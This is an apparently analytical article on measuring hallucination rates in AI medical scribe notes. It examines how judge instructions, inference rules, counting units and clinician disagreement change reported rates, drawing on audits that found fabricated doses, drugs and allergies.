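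The choice of antibiotics raises a different problem because national guidelines differ. *Beyond Literal Summarization* defends the non-penicillin regimen by arguing that amoxicillin is standard therapy, so a patient with an allergy needs an alternative. That is correct in England. In the US, the preferred treatment contains no penicillin, according to *ACG Clinical Guideline* (2024), from the American College of Gastroenterology, and Ventoso and Moss (2026), in *Practice Tips From the Updated Helicobacter pylori Treatment Guidelines*.

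| | NICE | American College of Gastroenterology |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred first treatment | Proton pump inhibitor, amoxicillin, and either clarithromycin or metronidazole | Proton pump inhibitor, bismuth, tetracycline and metronidazole |
| With a penicillin allergy | Proton pump inhibitor, clarithromycin and metronidazole (a bismuth regimen after earlier clarithromycin) | The same as without one |
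| Usual length | 7 days | 14 days |

The American guideline also restricts clarithromycin to infections that have tested susceptible to it. A judge could therefore accept clarithromycin and metronidazole as consistent with guidelines for an allergic patient in London, but the same entry would go against current advice in Boston.

Many doctors don't follow the guideline. Ventoso and Moss report that clarithromycin with a proton pump inhibitor and a third drug made up more than 80% of US treatments from 2016 to 2019, even though the 2017 guideline recommended it only for a limited group of patients. When that treatment failed, about half of the patients received exactly the same prescription again. A scribe that filled in the recommended drugs during those years would often have recorded something the doctor didn't prescribe, though practice may have changed since the 2024 guideline.

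The sample note avoids most of this because it names no antibiotic, but it treats the allergy as settled. The man reports only a rash from years ago. About 10% of people in the US have an unproven penicillin allergy. The guideline recommends allergy testing for them, partly because most of the later treatments rely on amoxicillin, according to Ventoso and Moss (Moss co-wrote the guideline). A note that advises checking the allergy before anyone prescribes amoxicillin would protect him just as well, and he could still take the drug if he turned out not to be allergic.

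### Findings that nobody voiced

Plausibility can sometimes support a diagnosis, because a diagnosis is a conclusion from evidence. An examination finding is part of that evidence, so a scribe can't infer it from what is usually true of similar patients.

A made-up example shows what goes wrong. Suppose 5% of patients with a certain kind of cough have pneumonia. A doctor who listens to their chests hears something abnormal in 60% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the rest. If the doctor listens and hears nothing abnormal, the probability of pneumonia falls to:

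(0.05 × 0.40) / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 2.3%

Now suppose nobody listened to the patient's lungs, and the scribe wrote "lungs clear" because most patients' lungs are clear. It would have written the same for a patient with pneumonia, so the probability of pneumonia is still 5%. A reader who trusts the note will think it is 2.3%, less than half the actual risk, even though the invented finding is probably true.

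The prompt by Fatehi and colleagues guards against this by allowing only findings that the clinician describes and vital signs whose values someone states. In their example, the dialogue contained no vital signs and the GPT-4.1 note had "Vital Signs: Not documented", so a reader can see that the scribe had no readings.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* is more permissive. Its judge accepts "hemodynamically stable" and "in no acute distress" as standard summaries if the patient's vital signs are normal. Normal vital signs support "hemodynamically stable", which is largely a summary of pulse and blood pressure, but they don't establish "in no acute distress", which describes how a patient looks and behaves. Someone can be in severe pain with a normal pulse, or feel well despite high blood pressure.

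The sample visit doesn't meet even this condition, because nobody reported any vital signs. The paper assumes they were normal, and so uses one unvoiced finding to justify another.

The two halves of "Alert, in no acute distress" also need different evidence. The conversation supports "alert", because the man answers each question sensibly, remembers his ibuprofen dose and asks whether his condition is serious. It offers much less support for "in no acute distress", because he describes the pain as "pretty bad" and a transcript can't show whether he was pale, sweating or bent over in his chair.

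Many clinicians would find this objection pedantic. They routinely write "no acute distress", and the doctor in the sample visit almost certainly saw how the man looked. It would be odd for a doctor to tell a worried patient that he appears alert and undistressed, so the absence of such a remark from the transcript is only weak evidence against the phrase.

This defence works for general appearance, which anyone facing the patient can see. It is much weaker for findings that require the doctor to do something. The doctor announces a quick examination and then describes only the abdomen, so a reader has no reason to think the doctor also listened to the man's lungs. The defence fails completely for the telephone consultations that Fox and colleagues tested, where scribes wrote up examinations that nobody could have done.

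Even for general appearance, the defence shows only that the doctor probably looked at the patient, not what the doctor saw, since doctors also look at patients who are in distress. Video could support a claim about appearance, but a scribe that records only sound needs the doctor's own account, either spoken during the visit or dictated afterwards. For "hemodynamically stable", readings that a nurse entered in the record would be enough.

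A doctor could also set up a template that inserts "no acute distress" unless they say otherwise. The phrase would then reflect the doctor's usual findings, and it would be wrong whenever the doctor noticed a patient's distress but didn't mention it. Without better evidence, the sample note's Objective section should begin with the epigastric tenderness, which the doctor did describe.

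## How much does the hallucination rate change with the rule?

A judge that accepts the sample note's inferred ulcer, and the referral and examination finding that nobody said aloud, will give the note a lower hallucination rate than a judge that rejects them. Two experiments published in 2026 measured the size of such differences. One compared a literal judge with a judge that allows inference on the same notes, and the other changed only a reviewer's instructions.

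### The same notes at 35.2% and 9.1%

For *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani and colleagues had a language model write a SOAP note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts from specialties such as cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. The two judges and human annotators then checked the notes.

| Who checked the notes | Mean hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Literal judge | 35.2% |
| Inference-allowing judge | 9.1% |
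| Human annotators | 10.4% |

The paper doesn't give a formula for the rate. Its method sorts claims into supported and hallucinated, so the figures are presumably the share of each note's claims classed as hallucinated, averaged over the 100 notes.

The literal judge's rate is 3.9 times the other judge's. Both judged the same notes, so the whole difference of 26.1 percentage points comes from how the judges worked. A judge told to accept more will almost always flag less, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. The gap is large enough that a hospital might reject the software if it saw only the literal judge's rate, but buy it if it saw only the other.

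Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the literal judge's extra flags are artefacts of the evaluation, because its rate (35.2%) was far above the annotators' rate (10.4%), while the inference-allowing judge came within 1.3 points of the annotators. They describe the literal judge's rate as "nearly three times" the annotators', but it is 3.4 times as high. These three averages are not enough to establish that the extra flags are artefacts.

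The drop also combines the effects of accepting synonyms and accepting inferences, which a strict entailment rule would separate. The paper doesn't divide the 26.1 points between them, but it lists both judges' verdicts on 15 claims. The judges disagreed on ten, of which five are rewordings, such as "emesis" and "lisinopril", and five are inferences, such as the ulcer. If the same split held across all 100 notes, a judge that accepted rewordings but not inferences would report a rate of about 22%. This estimate is very rough because Vachhani and colleagues chose the 15 claims as illustrations, but it suggests that a good part of the drop may have nothing to do with clinical inference. A hospital that objects to inferred diagnoses but not to "emesis" would want to know the rate under that rule.

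### Three changes at once

The judges differed in more than how they treated inference. The second judge had a new prompt, received entries from medical vocabularies and drug lists, and searched the facts from all four parts of the note. It could have accepted "lisinopril" because its prompt included a rule that brand and generic names are equivalent, or because the drug list links lisinopril to Zestril. It could have accepted the non-penicillin regimen because it found the allergy under Subjective, or because its prompt included an instruction to accept reasonable inferences.

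Testing every combination of the three changes would take eight judges, and the paper reports two. A third, with the new prompt but without the vocabularies, would have helped anyone who wants to copy the method, since building and maintaining a medical knowledge base is much more work than rewriting a prompt. The paper doesn't name the model behind either judge, so another team can't repeat the comparison exactly.

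### Similar averages can hide different errors

The paper's main evidence that the inference-allowing judge is accurate is that the two rates, 9.1% and 10.4%, are close. But two reviewers can report nearly equal hallucination rates and still disagree about which claims are wrong.

If a clinician flags 10 of the 100 claims in a note and a judge flags 9, they may have flagged nine of the same claims or none.

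| Claims both flagged | Only the clinician flagged | Only the judge flagged | Same verdict, out of 100 claims | Clinician's flags that the judge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 81 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 91 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 90% |

If the clinician is right, the judge in the first row misses every error and raises nine false alarms, yet its hallucination rate is only one percentage point lower than the clinician's. The two still agree on 81 claims because both accept most of the note, so high overall agreement wouldn't show that they flag the same claims either. The last column is more informative, but *Beyond Literal Summarization* doesn't report a comparable figure. Averaging over 100 notes can hide more disagreement, since a judge may flag too much in some notes and too little in others.

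The comparison also depends on what the annotators did. The paper doesn't report how many there were, what instructions they followed, or whether they saw the judges' verdicts. In the acknowledgements, Vachhani and colleagues thank one physician for manually verifying the notes. If the annotators were asked to accept reasonable inferences, the similar rates may show only that people and software applied the same rule. The paper describes the 1.3-point gap as consistent with normal variation between annotators, but doesn't report how much its annotators varied.

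### Did the second judge still catch fabrications?

A judge that accepted everything would report a hallucination rate of 0%, so a lower rate is an improvement only if the judge still catches real errors. According to *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the two judges agree on genuine hallucinations, which confirms that allowing inference doesn't make a judge accept fabrications. The paper gives two examples of such hallucinations, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, a group of drugs that includes some antibiotics.

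Neither claim appears in the paper's sample note. The examples may come from another draft, or Vachhani and colleagues may have written them to illustrate the categories. Either way, readers can't use the sample note to check that the judge detected a fabrication.

They are also easy examples, because nothing in the visit suggests colorectal cancer or sulfonamides. The printed note contains harder ones, such as the unsupported age and pack-year figure, but the paper lists neither among the hallucinations. The pack-year figure would be a particularly good test, because a judge that allows inference might mistake it for a translation.

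The paper describes the second judge's remaining flags as mainly invented medical history and unsupported medications. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no counts, and the flags don't reveal which hallucinations the judge missed.

Vendors such as Augnito, where Vachhani and colleagues work, also benefit from a rule that produces lower error rates. This doesn't make the result wrong, and few clinicians would count "emesis" as a hallucination. But the vendors' interest is a good reason for someone outside the industry to repeat the comparison and publish the verdict on each claim.

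### Changing only the instruction

Fox and colleagues ran a better controlled experiment. In their main audit, a panel of models tried to refute each of 5,898 candidate errors and upheld 618. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one upheld error. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowered that share to 24.8%, so the rate depends on which errors are counted.

To test how much the panel's instructions mattered, one of its models re-reviewed the 1,295 candidate errors in about a fifth of the notes under a new instruction. The original instruction told the model to refute a candidate if it defensibly could or if it was uncertain. The new one told it to uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the problem was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same. A software check would have stopped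 the run if the prompts had differed anywhere except in the instruction and its closing question.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidate errors upheld | Notes with at least one, out of 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 121 (9.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 230 (17.8%) | 63 (54.8%) |
| Panel: both models, with GPT-5.4 settling splits | Refute if defensible | 134 (10.3%) | 32 (27.8%) |
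| Claude Opus 5 | Uphold if worth correcting | 1,023 (79.0%) | 111 (96.5%) |

Under the new instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld every candidate it had upheld before, plus another 902. This is stronger evidence that wording matters than the comparison in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, because only the instruction changed. The share of candidates upheld rose by 69.7 percentage points from 9.3%, making it about 8.5 times as high. The percentage-point difference is easier to interpret, because the ratio depends heavily on the low starting point and would have stayed below 11 even if every candidate had been upheld.

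The rate also depended on which model judged the notes. With the same instruction, GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, so two hospitals using different judges could apply the same written rule and get very different rates. Anyone who reports a rate from an LLM judge should therefore name the model as well as the rule.

Adding a second model and a tiebreak barely changed the rate, but it changed which notes the reviewers flagged. Claude Opus 5 alone and the full panel, which included Claude Opus 5, each flagged 32 notes, but they had only 27 in common.

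The instruction can also change how products compare. Under the original instruction, the share of candidates that the panel upheld was about 4.5 times as high for one scribe as for another. Under the new instruction, the largest ratio between any two scribes was only 1.2, and two of the three scribes changed places. Fox and colleagues don't rank the products, partly because one received transcripts and the others heard audio, but a buyer who did rank them could get a different order by rewording the prompt.

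However, the experiment doesn't isolate the gap between a literal rule and one that allows defensible inferences, because its two instructions also differ in how serious and how clear-cut an error must be. The candidates also include faults that aren't hallucinations. Omissions and text under the wrong heading make up about 46% of what Claude Opus 5 upheld under the new instruction. In this sample, it upheld 88.5% of the candidates for misplaced text, while the panel upheld 4.3%. So the 96.5% is the share of notes with something a reviewer might want to fix, and the share with a hallucination could be much lower.

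The experiment also doesn't show which rate is closest to the truth. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the panel had upheld. They judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be genuine errors, which suggests that the panel was too lenient. But the panel had rated all 13 as important, and the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw, including 32 of 33 upheld errors. They may have tended to agree with any candidate error they were shown.

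Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since they build evaluation tools and their findings encourage hospitals to examine error rates more closely. They published their prompts and verdicts, so other researchers can check the work. They ran the panel only once, so nobody knows how much the figures would vary if the same models reviewed the same notes again.

### "Strict" can raise or lower the rate

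The two papers use "strict" in opposite senses. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the judge with strict criteria rejects any claim in the note that nobody stated. In Fox and colleagues' paper, a strict reviewer dismisses any alleged error it can defensibly refute, so strictness lowers the error count instead of raising it.

| | What has to meet a high standard | Rate under the "strict" rule | Rate under the other rule |
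|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Literal Summarization* | A claim in the note | 35.2% | 9.1% |
| Fox and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | An accusation against the note | 27.8% | 96.5% |

The 35.2% and 27.8% results are both labeled strict, but the instruction behind the 27.8% has more in common with the inference-allowing rule, since both give a defensible inference the benefit of the doubt. A reader comparing studies should check what reviewers did with doubtful claims, because reviewers who flag such claims will report a higher rate than reviewers who let them pass.

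### Two detectors and a comparison with doctors

Some studies publish more than one rate for the same notes. Bergman and colleagues (2026), in a preprint that Fox and colleagues describe, compared AI notes with clinician-written notes for 385 consultations in five countries. Bergman and colleagues are all affiliated with the vendor whose product they tested. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. If each consultation produced one AI note, the automated reviewer found errors in about 94 notes and the clinicians in about 24.

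The larger figure is again 3.9 times the smaller, but the similarity to the ratio between Vachhani and colleagues' two judges is a coincidence. Bergman and colleagues compared software with clinicians, and the two may have differed in how thoroughly they checked the notes as well as in the standard they applied. Probably the clinicians missed real errors in the other 70 or so notes and the software also raised false alarms. Showing clinicians the software's extra flags would help to distinguish missed errors from false alarms, although clinicians often disagree about whether a flag is justified.

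This result also weakens the case for using a human rate as the target. If people who read notes unaided overlook many errors, an accurate judge should report a higher rate than they do. The 9.1% from the judge that allows inference would then be close to the annotators' 10.4% partly because both missed errors.

Applying the same rule to notes that doctors wrote themselves gives a baseline for the AI rate. In another vendor's study, which Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes for the same visits. Some of the 20% may be real mistakes by doctors, and some may be ordinary clinical inference that the reviewers' standard didn't allow. The difference of 11 percentage points is more useful than either rate alone for deciding whether the AI notes are worse.

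### Claims, sentences and notes

Even under one rule, the hallucination rate depends on whether researchers count claims, sentences or whole notes. The sample note contains the sentence "Former smoker with a 15 pack-year history, quit 10 years ago." The visit supports two of the sentence's three claims, but not the pack-year figure. If this sentence were the whole note, the hallucination rate would be 33% counted by claim and 100% counted by sentence or by note.

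Studies use all three units. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), whose authors include Elham Asgari and Dominic Pimenta of the London company Tortus AI, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences, as Fox and colleagues report. This rate can't be compared directly with the 31.3% of notes, because a note has many sentences and one bad sentence is enough to flag it.

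If each item in a note has the same chance *p* of being hallucinated, independently of the others, the chance that a note with *n* items contains at least one hallucination is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the sentence rate and to the inference-allowing judge's 9.1%, taken as a rate per claim.

| Sentences or claims in the note | Notes flagged if 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated | Notes flagged if 9.1% of claims are hallucinated |
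|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 61% |
| 20 | 26% | 85% |
| 40 | 45% | 98% |

So the 9.1% that *Beyond Literal Summarization* presents as a low rate could mean that most of the notes contain a hallucination. Comparing it directly with the 31.3% of notes in the audit by Fox and colleagues might make the first set of notes look better, when it could easily be worse.

These conversions are only rough, because errors aren't independent. In 100 notes of 20 sentences each, a rate of 1.47% means about 29 hallucinated sentences. Those could be in 29 different notes or all in two, and there is no way to tell which without the individual verdicts.

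Real errors seem to cluster somewhat. Fox and colleagues estimate that their 618 upheld findings represent about 265 distinct errors, because several searches often found the same one. If those 265 errors were scattered at random, they would appear in about 210 of the 565 notes, but the findings were in 177. The repeats also inflate the number of errors per note, which is 1.1 if every finding is counted and about 0.5 if only distinct errors are. They don't affect the share of notes with at least one error.

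A rate per claim has a similar weakness because it depends on how a reviewer separates the claims. In the sample note, the patient denies "dysphagia, hematemesis, melena, or hematochezia", which a reviewer could count as one claim or four. If a note has 20 claims and two are hallucinated, the rate is 10%. If a second reviewer splits a four-part denial into separate claims, the total rises to 23 and the rate falls to 8.7%. This 1.3-point difference is as large as the gap between the inference-allowing judge and the human annotators, and the paper doesn't report whether the judge and annotators used the same list of claims.

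Rates per note avoid this problem but tend to penalise long notes. A product whose notes are twice as long as a competitor's could look worse even if each sentence is just as reliable. Length made little difference in the one case where Fox and colleagues could test it. A scribe that wrote both a short and a detailed note for each consultation had 0.46 upheld findings per short note and 0.45 per detailed note.

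Omissions need a different denominator, because a missing fact isn't one of the note's claims or sentences. The doctors in the sentence-level study therefore measured omissions against the transcript, and found that the notes left out something important from 3.45% of its sentences. Adding this to the 1.47% would not give a total error rate, because the 1.47% is a share of the note's sentences.

Rates are safer to compare when they use the same unit. Fox and colleagues found at least one omission in 15.4% of notes, and a pilot in which physicians checked their own AI-drafted notes found at least one in 18% of notes. Both figures are shares of notes, but the studies used different products and reviewers, so the similarity doesn't validate either method. If a study publishes every claim with its verdict and the note it came from, readers can calculate both the rate per claim and the rate per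 note.

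## Do clinicians agree on which inferences are reasonable?

A rule like Abridge's, which accepts whatever most clinicians would infer, works only if clinicians tend to infer the same things. The annotators' average hallucination rate of 10.4% in *Beyond Literal Summarization* can't show whether clinicians agree, because it doesn't identify the claims each annotator flagged. Testing agreement requires several clinicians to judge the same claims separately, and a measure of how well their judgments match.

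### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same verdict. It can flatter them, because two people who toss a coin for every verdict will still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For both coefficients, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Kappa is calculated as if each person answered at random, saying "yes" at their own usual rate. For a yes/no question, AC1 sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" verdicts. Under this formula, chance agreement peaks at 0.5 when half the verdicts are "yes" and shrinks as one answer becomes more common.

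The table shows two made-up cases in which clinicians A and B each decide whether 100 claims are errors.

| Claims judged | Both say error | Only A | Only B | Neither | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 claims that software flagged | 31 | 19 | 19 | 31 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| All 100 claims in a long note | 0 | 10 | 9 | 81 | 81% | −0.10 | 0.77 |

In the second row, A and B never pick out the same error, yet AC1 is high because they agree about the many sound claims. Some researchers prefer AC1 because kappa can be low even when two people agree on nearly everything. The two coefficients can differ widely in practice. The two models on Fox and colleagues' panel agreed on 86.2% of candidate errors, with a kappa of 0.44. The published figures imply an AC1 of about 0.82 for the same verdicts.

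### Ten clinicians and an AC1 of 0.24

The most direct test is an August 2026 preprint by Henry Bergman and three colleagues, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?* Some of them also worked on the five-country comparison of AI and clinician notes. Ten external clinicians decided whether an automated judge's flags marked real documentation errors. Their agreement was only 0.24 (AC1), according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), a companion to their audit of commercial scribes.

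If the clinicians could answer only yes or no, chance agreement was at most 0.5, so an AC1 of 0.24 means that two clinicians agreed, on average, on at most 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 62% of the flags. The automated judge's verdicts fell within the range of the clinicians' own, but the clinicians differed so much that this is an easy standard to meet.

People can disagree often and still form majorities, so this result doesn't prove that "most clinicians" is an empty standard. Suppose all ten judged every flag and the average pair agreed on 62% of them. They might have split eight to two on about four flags in five and seven to three on the rest, which would give nearly every flag a clear majority verdict. Or they might have been unanimous on just under a third of the flags and split five to five on the others, so that Abridge's criterion would give no answer for most flags. Both patterns produce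 the same AC1, and we would need the individual votes to distinguish them.

The figure also covers documentation errors in general, not just inferences, and a clinician might reject a flag because the error seemed too small to matter. Flagged claims are harder to judge than the rest of a note, so agreement across whole notes would probably be higher. The study comes from a scribe vendor, although it isn't obvious how a vendor would benefit from finding that clinicians disagree about errors.

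### Two clinicians who accepted almost every flag

In Fox and colleagues' blinded check of the panel, a physician who co-wrote the paper judged 30 alleged errors, with the full note and transcript for each. An independent clinician later judged 16 other alleged errors.

| Reviewer | Upheld by the panel: judged genuine | 95% interval | Refused by the panel: judged genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician author | 20 of 21 | 77% to 99% | 9 of 9 |
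| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% | 4 of 4 |

The last column of results undermines the first column's apparently good evidence that the panel's findings are real, because the clinicians together accepted 45 of the 46 allegations they saw. That result could come from careful reviewers if 45 of the allegations were real errors, but reviewers who accept any plausible allegation could produce much the same result even if only 20 were real.

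Nobody had established that the refused candidates were false, so they couldn't show whether the clinicians tended to accept flags. The panel had to refuse anything it could defensibly refute, so a refused candidate could still describe a real fault. The clinicians may have applied a stricter standard to the notes than the panel did. Fox and colleagues interpret the result this way, but acknowledge that the checks can't rule out a tendency to accept flags.

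Showing clinicians some deliberately false allegations would distinguish the two explanations. For the sample visit, a false allegation might be that the note invented the penicillin allergy, which the patient plainly reports. A clinician who upheld that allegation would be trusting it more than the transcript.

The physician author also looked at ten omissions that the panel had refused to count, gave a verdict on eight, and agreed with the panel on all eight, despite rejecting all nine of the panel's refusals in another exercise. The omissions may have been less important, or the answers may have depended on how the question was put. No item went to both clinicians, so the study can't show whether they would have agreed with each other.

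### Applying the rule to someone else's notes

Another way to test a rule is to apply it to notes that competent doctors wrote themselves. If it also flags many of those, the doctors may have made mistakes or known things that nobody said aloud, or the rule may be flagging ordinary clinical writing.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compared AI notes with physicians' notes for 97 recorded outpatient visits in five specialties. Suki's scribe wrote the AI notes, and all the researchers have commercial ties to Suki. Physicians wrote their notes from the same recordings and transcripts. Two evaluators judged each note without knowing whether AI or a physician had written it. Their judgments produced the rates mentioned earlier, 31% for AI notes and 20% for physicians' notes.

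Unspoken knowledge from the exam room is unlikely to explain the 20%, because none of these physicians had taken part in the visits. Much like the scribe, they had to work out what another doctor was thinking. The more likely explanations are mistakes, inferences the evaluators didn't accept, or both. Only one physician wrote the notes for each specialty, so a few people's habits could also have changed the rate considerably.

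Evaluators in the study by Palm and colleagues answered yes or no to "Are any inaccuracies due to hallucinated content?", which left each of them to decide whether an inferred diagnosis counts. The study reports high agreement, with an RWG of 0.94. RWG compares the spread of the evaluators' answers with the spread that random answering would produce, and 1 means all the answers were the same. But two evaluators can both answer "yes" about a note while objecting to different sentences, so even perfect agreement on this question wouldn't show that they shared a standard for inference.

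Suki has since reported much worse results with the same basic questionnaire. Its white paper *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* reports that raters of 84 paired notes from four specialties couldn't agree on what counted as a hallucination. The same raters' consistency also varied with the model that had written the note. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows, researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality* reports that Suki is exploring its own rubric, which gives it a reason to find fault with the old one. Even so, Suki's two results together are a poor basis for treating 20% as the rate at which doctors hallucinate.

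Fatehi and colleagues ran their verifier on the 250 reference notes that came with their synthetic dataset. It flagged ten critical unsupported claims in nine notes (3.6%), including a drug that appears nowhere in the dialogue. The visits never took place, so the claims can't have come from something a doctor knew beyond the text. The drug looks like an error in the reference note. But a minority of the ten flags fell into categories that the system otherwise treats as normal documentation, and some of those may reflect the verifier's rule more than errors in the notes. No clinician checked the verifier's verdicts, so it is uncertain how many of the flags are real errors.

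Fox and colleagues ran a much stricter audit for *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They had models compare 98 clinician-written reference notes with their transcripts, with instructions not to penalise valid paraphrase. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in a British collection of mock consultations and 7.1 in an American one. In the British notes, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts, which a clinician may have left out on purpose. Others were harder to excuse, such as a note that recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

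That audit is a good reason not to treat a clinician's note as an answer key. It is weaker evidence that clinicians write bad notes, because no note can meet its standard, whether the note is careless or just concise. The next step would be to ask each note's author where the flagged claims came from. The author may have seen a claim in the chart or misheard something. These call for different responses, and a transcript can't show which happened.

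### Why a patient record is easier to check against

Clinicians agree much more when they check statements against a written record. In Chung and colleagues' study, clinicians labelling single claims from machine-written hospital summaries reached an AC1 of 0.88. The AI checker's 93.2% agreement with clinicians, mentioned earlier, is from the published paper (92.7% in the preprint).

The preprint compares the checker's score with the clinicians' 88.5% agreement and suggests that the checker outperforms the average clinician. The comparison is uneven because the checker was scored against a combined verdict, while the clinicians were scored against one another. Suppose each clinician picks the right label 94% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two of them will then agree on only about 0.94² + 0.06² ≈ 89% of claims, since either one can be wrong. A checker that scores 93% would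 be about as good as one of these clinicians.

The task is easier partly because everyone reads the same documents and partly because the question is narrower. An annotator has to decide whether the record supports "the patient has COPD" (a chronic lung disease), which may take one line from a progress note, and doesn't have to guess what the treating doctor was thinking. The model also generated the summaries from the record alone, so most of its claims had a source there.

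AC1 fell to 0.64 when doctors had written the summaries. Those doctors had read notes from other hospital units and talked to the patient and the care team, and the dataset contained none of this. Human-written claims also tend to be vaguer, so missing sources may not explain the whole drop. But the result fits the idea that agreement is harder when the author knows things the checker can't see.

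Agreement was also much lower on the doubtful claims. AC1 was 0.09 for machine-written claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", though selecting claims this way exaggerates the drop. Pairwise agreement on these claims was 34.0%, close to the one in three that would result if every claim split the three clinicians two to one. The high overall agreement therefore mostly reflects easy claims, and clinicians disagree on the claims that matter for telling inference from hallucination.

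### What a sound reference standard would need

In *Validating Digital Scribes* (2026), Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues found that none of the studies they reviewed had used an established, published validation framework. Reviewers building a reference standard for inference would start by judging single claims, because a verdict on a whole note doesn't show what the reviewer objected to. Chung and colleagues worked this way and released their annotations, which PhysioNet now hosts as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

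Clinicians also need to give a reason for each verdict. For example, six of ten might accept "peptic ulcer disease" in the sample note while four reject it. If the four think reflux is just as likely, the disagreement is medical, and more evidence could resolve it. But they may agree that an ulcer is likely and object that the doctor never said so. Test results won't resolve that disagreement, because it is about what an Assessment is for.

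Written criteria can reduce disagreement. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts without a rubric, kappa was 0.18. With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.66. The second run also used different facts, so the increase can't be attributed to the rubric alone. In their clinician checks, 25 of 32 severity grades matched the rubric's exactly and none was more than one grade away. Severity is different from support, but a rubric should help with judging support too. It could specify, for example, whether an unspoken diagnosis needs a matching order from the doctor.

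If seven of ten clinicians accept an inference, the 95% interval for the share of all similar clinicians who would accept it runs from about 40% to 89%, so this result doesn't establish that most would. If 21 of 30 accept it, the interval runs from about 52% to 83%, which is just enough to do so. Using 30 raters for every claim would take far too much time, given that Chung and colleagues' annotators spent 1,618 hours with three per claim. A sensible design would use two or three raters for most claims and add more when they disagree.

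The published standard should include how many clinicians voted each way. Majority voting gives a six-to-four split the same label as a unanimous verdict, so a judge that agrees with the four is marked wrong. With the vote counts, researchers could score judges mainly on claims where clinicians largely agree, and hospitals could decide whether six votes out of ten are enough to accept a diagnosis.

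## Which errors remain once valid inference is allowed?

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the claims that still failed once the judge allowed inference were mainly invented medical history and unsupported medication entries, though the paper doesn't give counts. Clinicians may disagree about an inferred ulcer, but few would defend listing a drug that nobody in the visit took or mentioned.

Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes gives a much fuller list of errors, from which its review panel excluded defensible inferences.

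### What the audit counted

The audit used 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios that the researchers wrote, most of which deliberately included details that scribes tend to get wrong. One scribe wrote two notes per consultation and the others wrote one, for a total of 565 notes.

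A language model searched each note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. The model flagged 13,678 possible errors and sent the 5,898 it rated most important to the panel. The panel upheld 618 findings, which appeared in 31.3% of the notes.

That percentage depends on the mix of consultations and products. It was 43.4% for the British recordings but 13.5% for the scenarios without planted traps. The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. The product with the lowest rate produced half of the notes, so weighting the three equally would raise the overall figure to about 35%. That product also received written transcripts while the other two worked from audio, so speech recognition errors may explain part of the gap.

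The 618 findings represent only about 265 distinct errors, and the table shows how much the repeats matter for the main groups.

| Kind of error | Upheld findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Consultations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy and medication errors | 111 | 47 | 33 |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 |
| Stated diagnosis missing from the note | 53 | 32 | 22 |
| Invented calendar dates | 44 | 20 | 17 |
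| Telephone history written up as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | No estimate | 11 |
| False denials of swelling or redness | 16 | No estimate | 4 |
| Options recorded as prescriptions | 14 | No estimate | 4 |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 |

Software formed these groups from the wording of each finding's description, so the boundaries between them are approximate. Models also graded the findings against a written rubric and rated 476 of 617 as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change treatment or affect safety. The importance filter and the panel had already removed most of the trivial errors, so these ratings don't show that most scribe errors are dangerous.

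### Wrong drugs and invented patients

In one consultation, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note had "500mg up to four times daily", which is half the dose. Another patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list had nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody mentioned. Inference can't justify either entry, because the transcripts contain the correct information and the notes change it.

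The most dangerous example involved a patient with chest pain. The clinician asked about allergies, the answer was inaudible on the recording, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who trusted the note might withhold it. Medical knowledge can't be used to infer what the patient said. "No known allergies" would also have been a guess, even though most people have no drug allergies, and it would have been dangerous if the patient had just named a drug. The transcript supports only "allergy status unclear, ask again".

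Some of the 111 findings in this group are omissions, so the total is not a count of hallucinations about drugs. In one omission, a patient answered the allergy question, but the note listed a new prescription and no allergy status.

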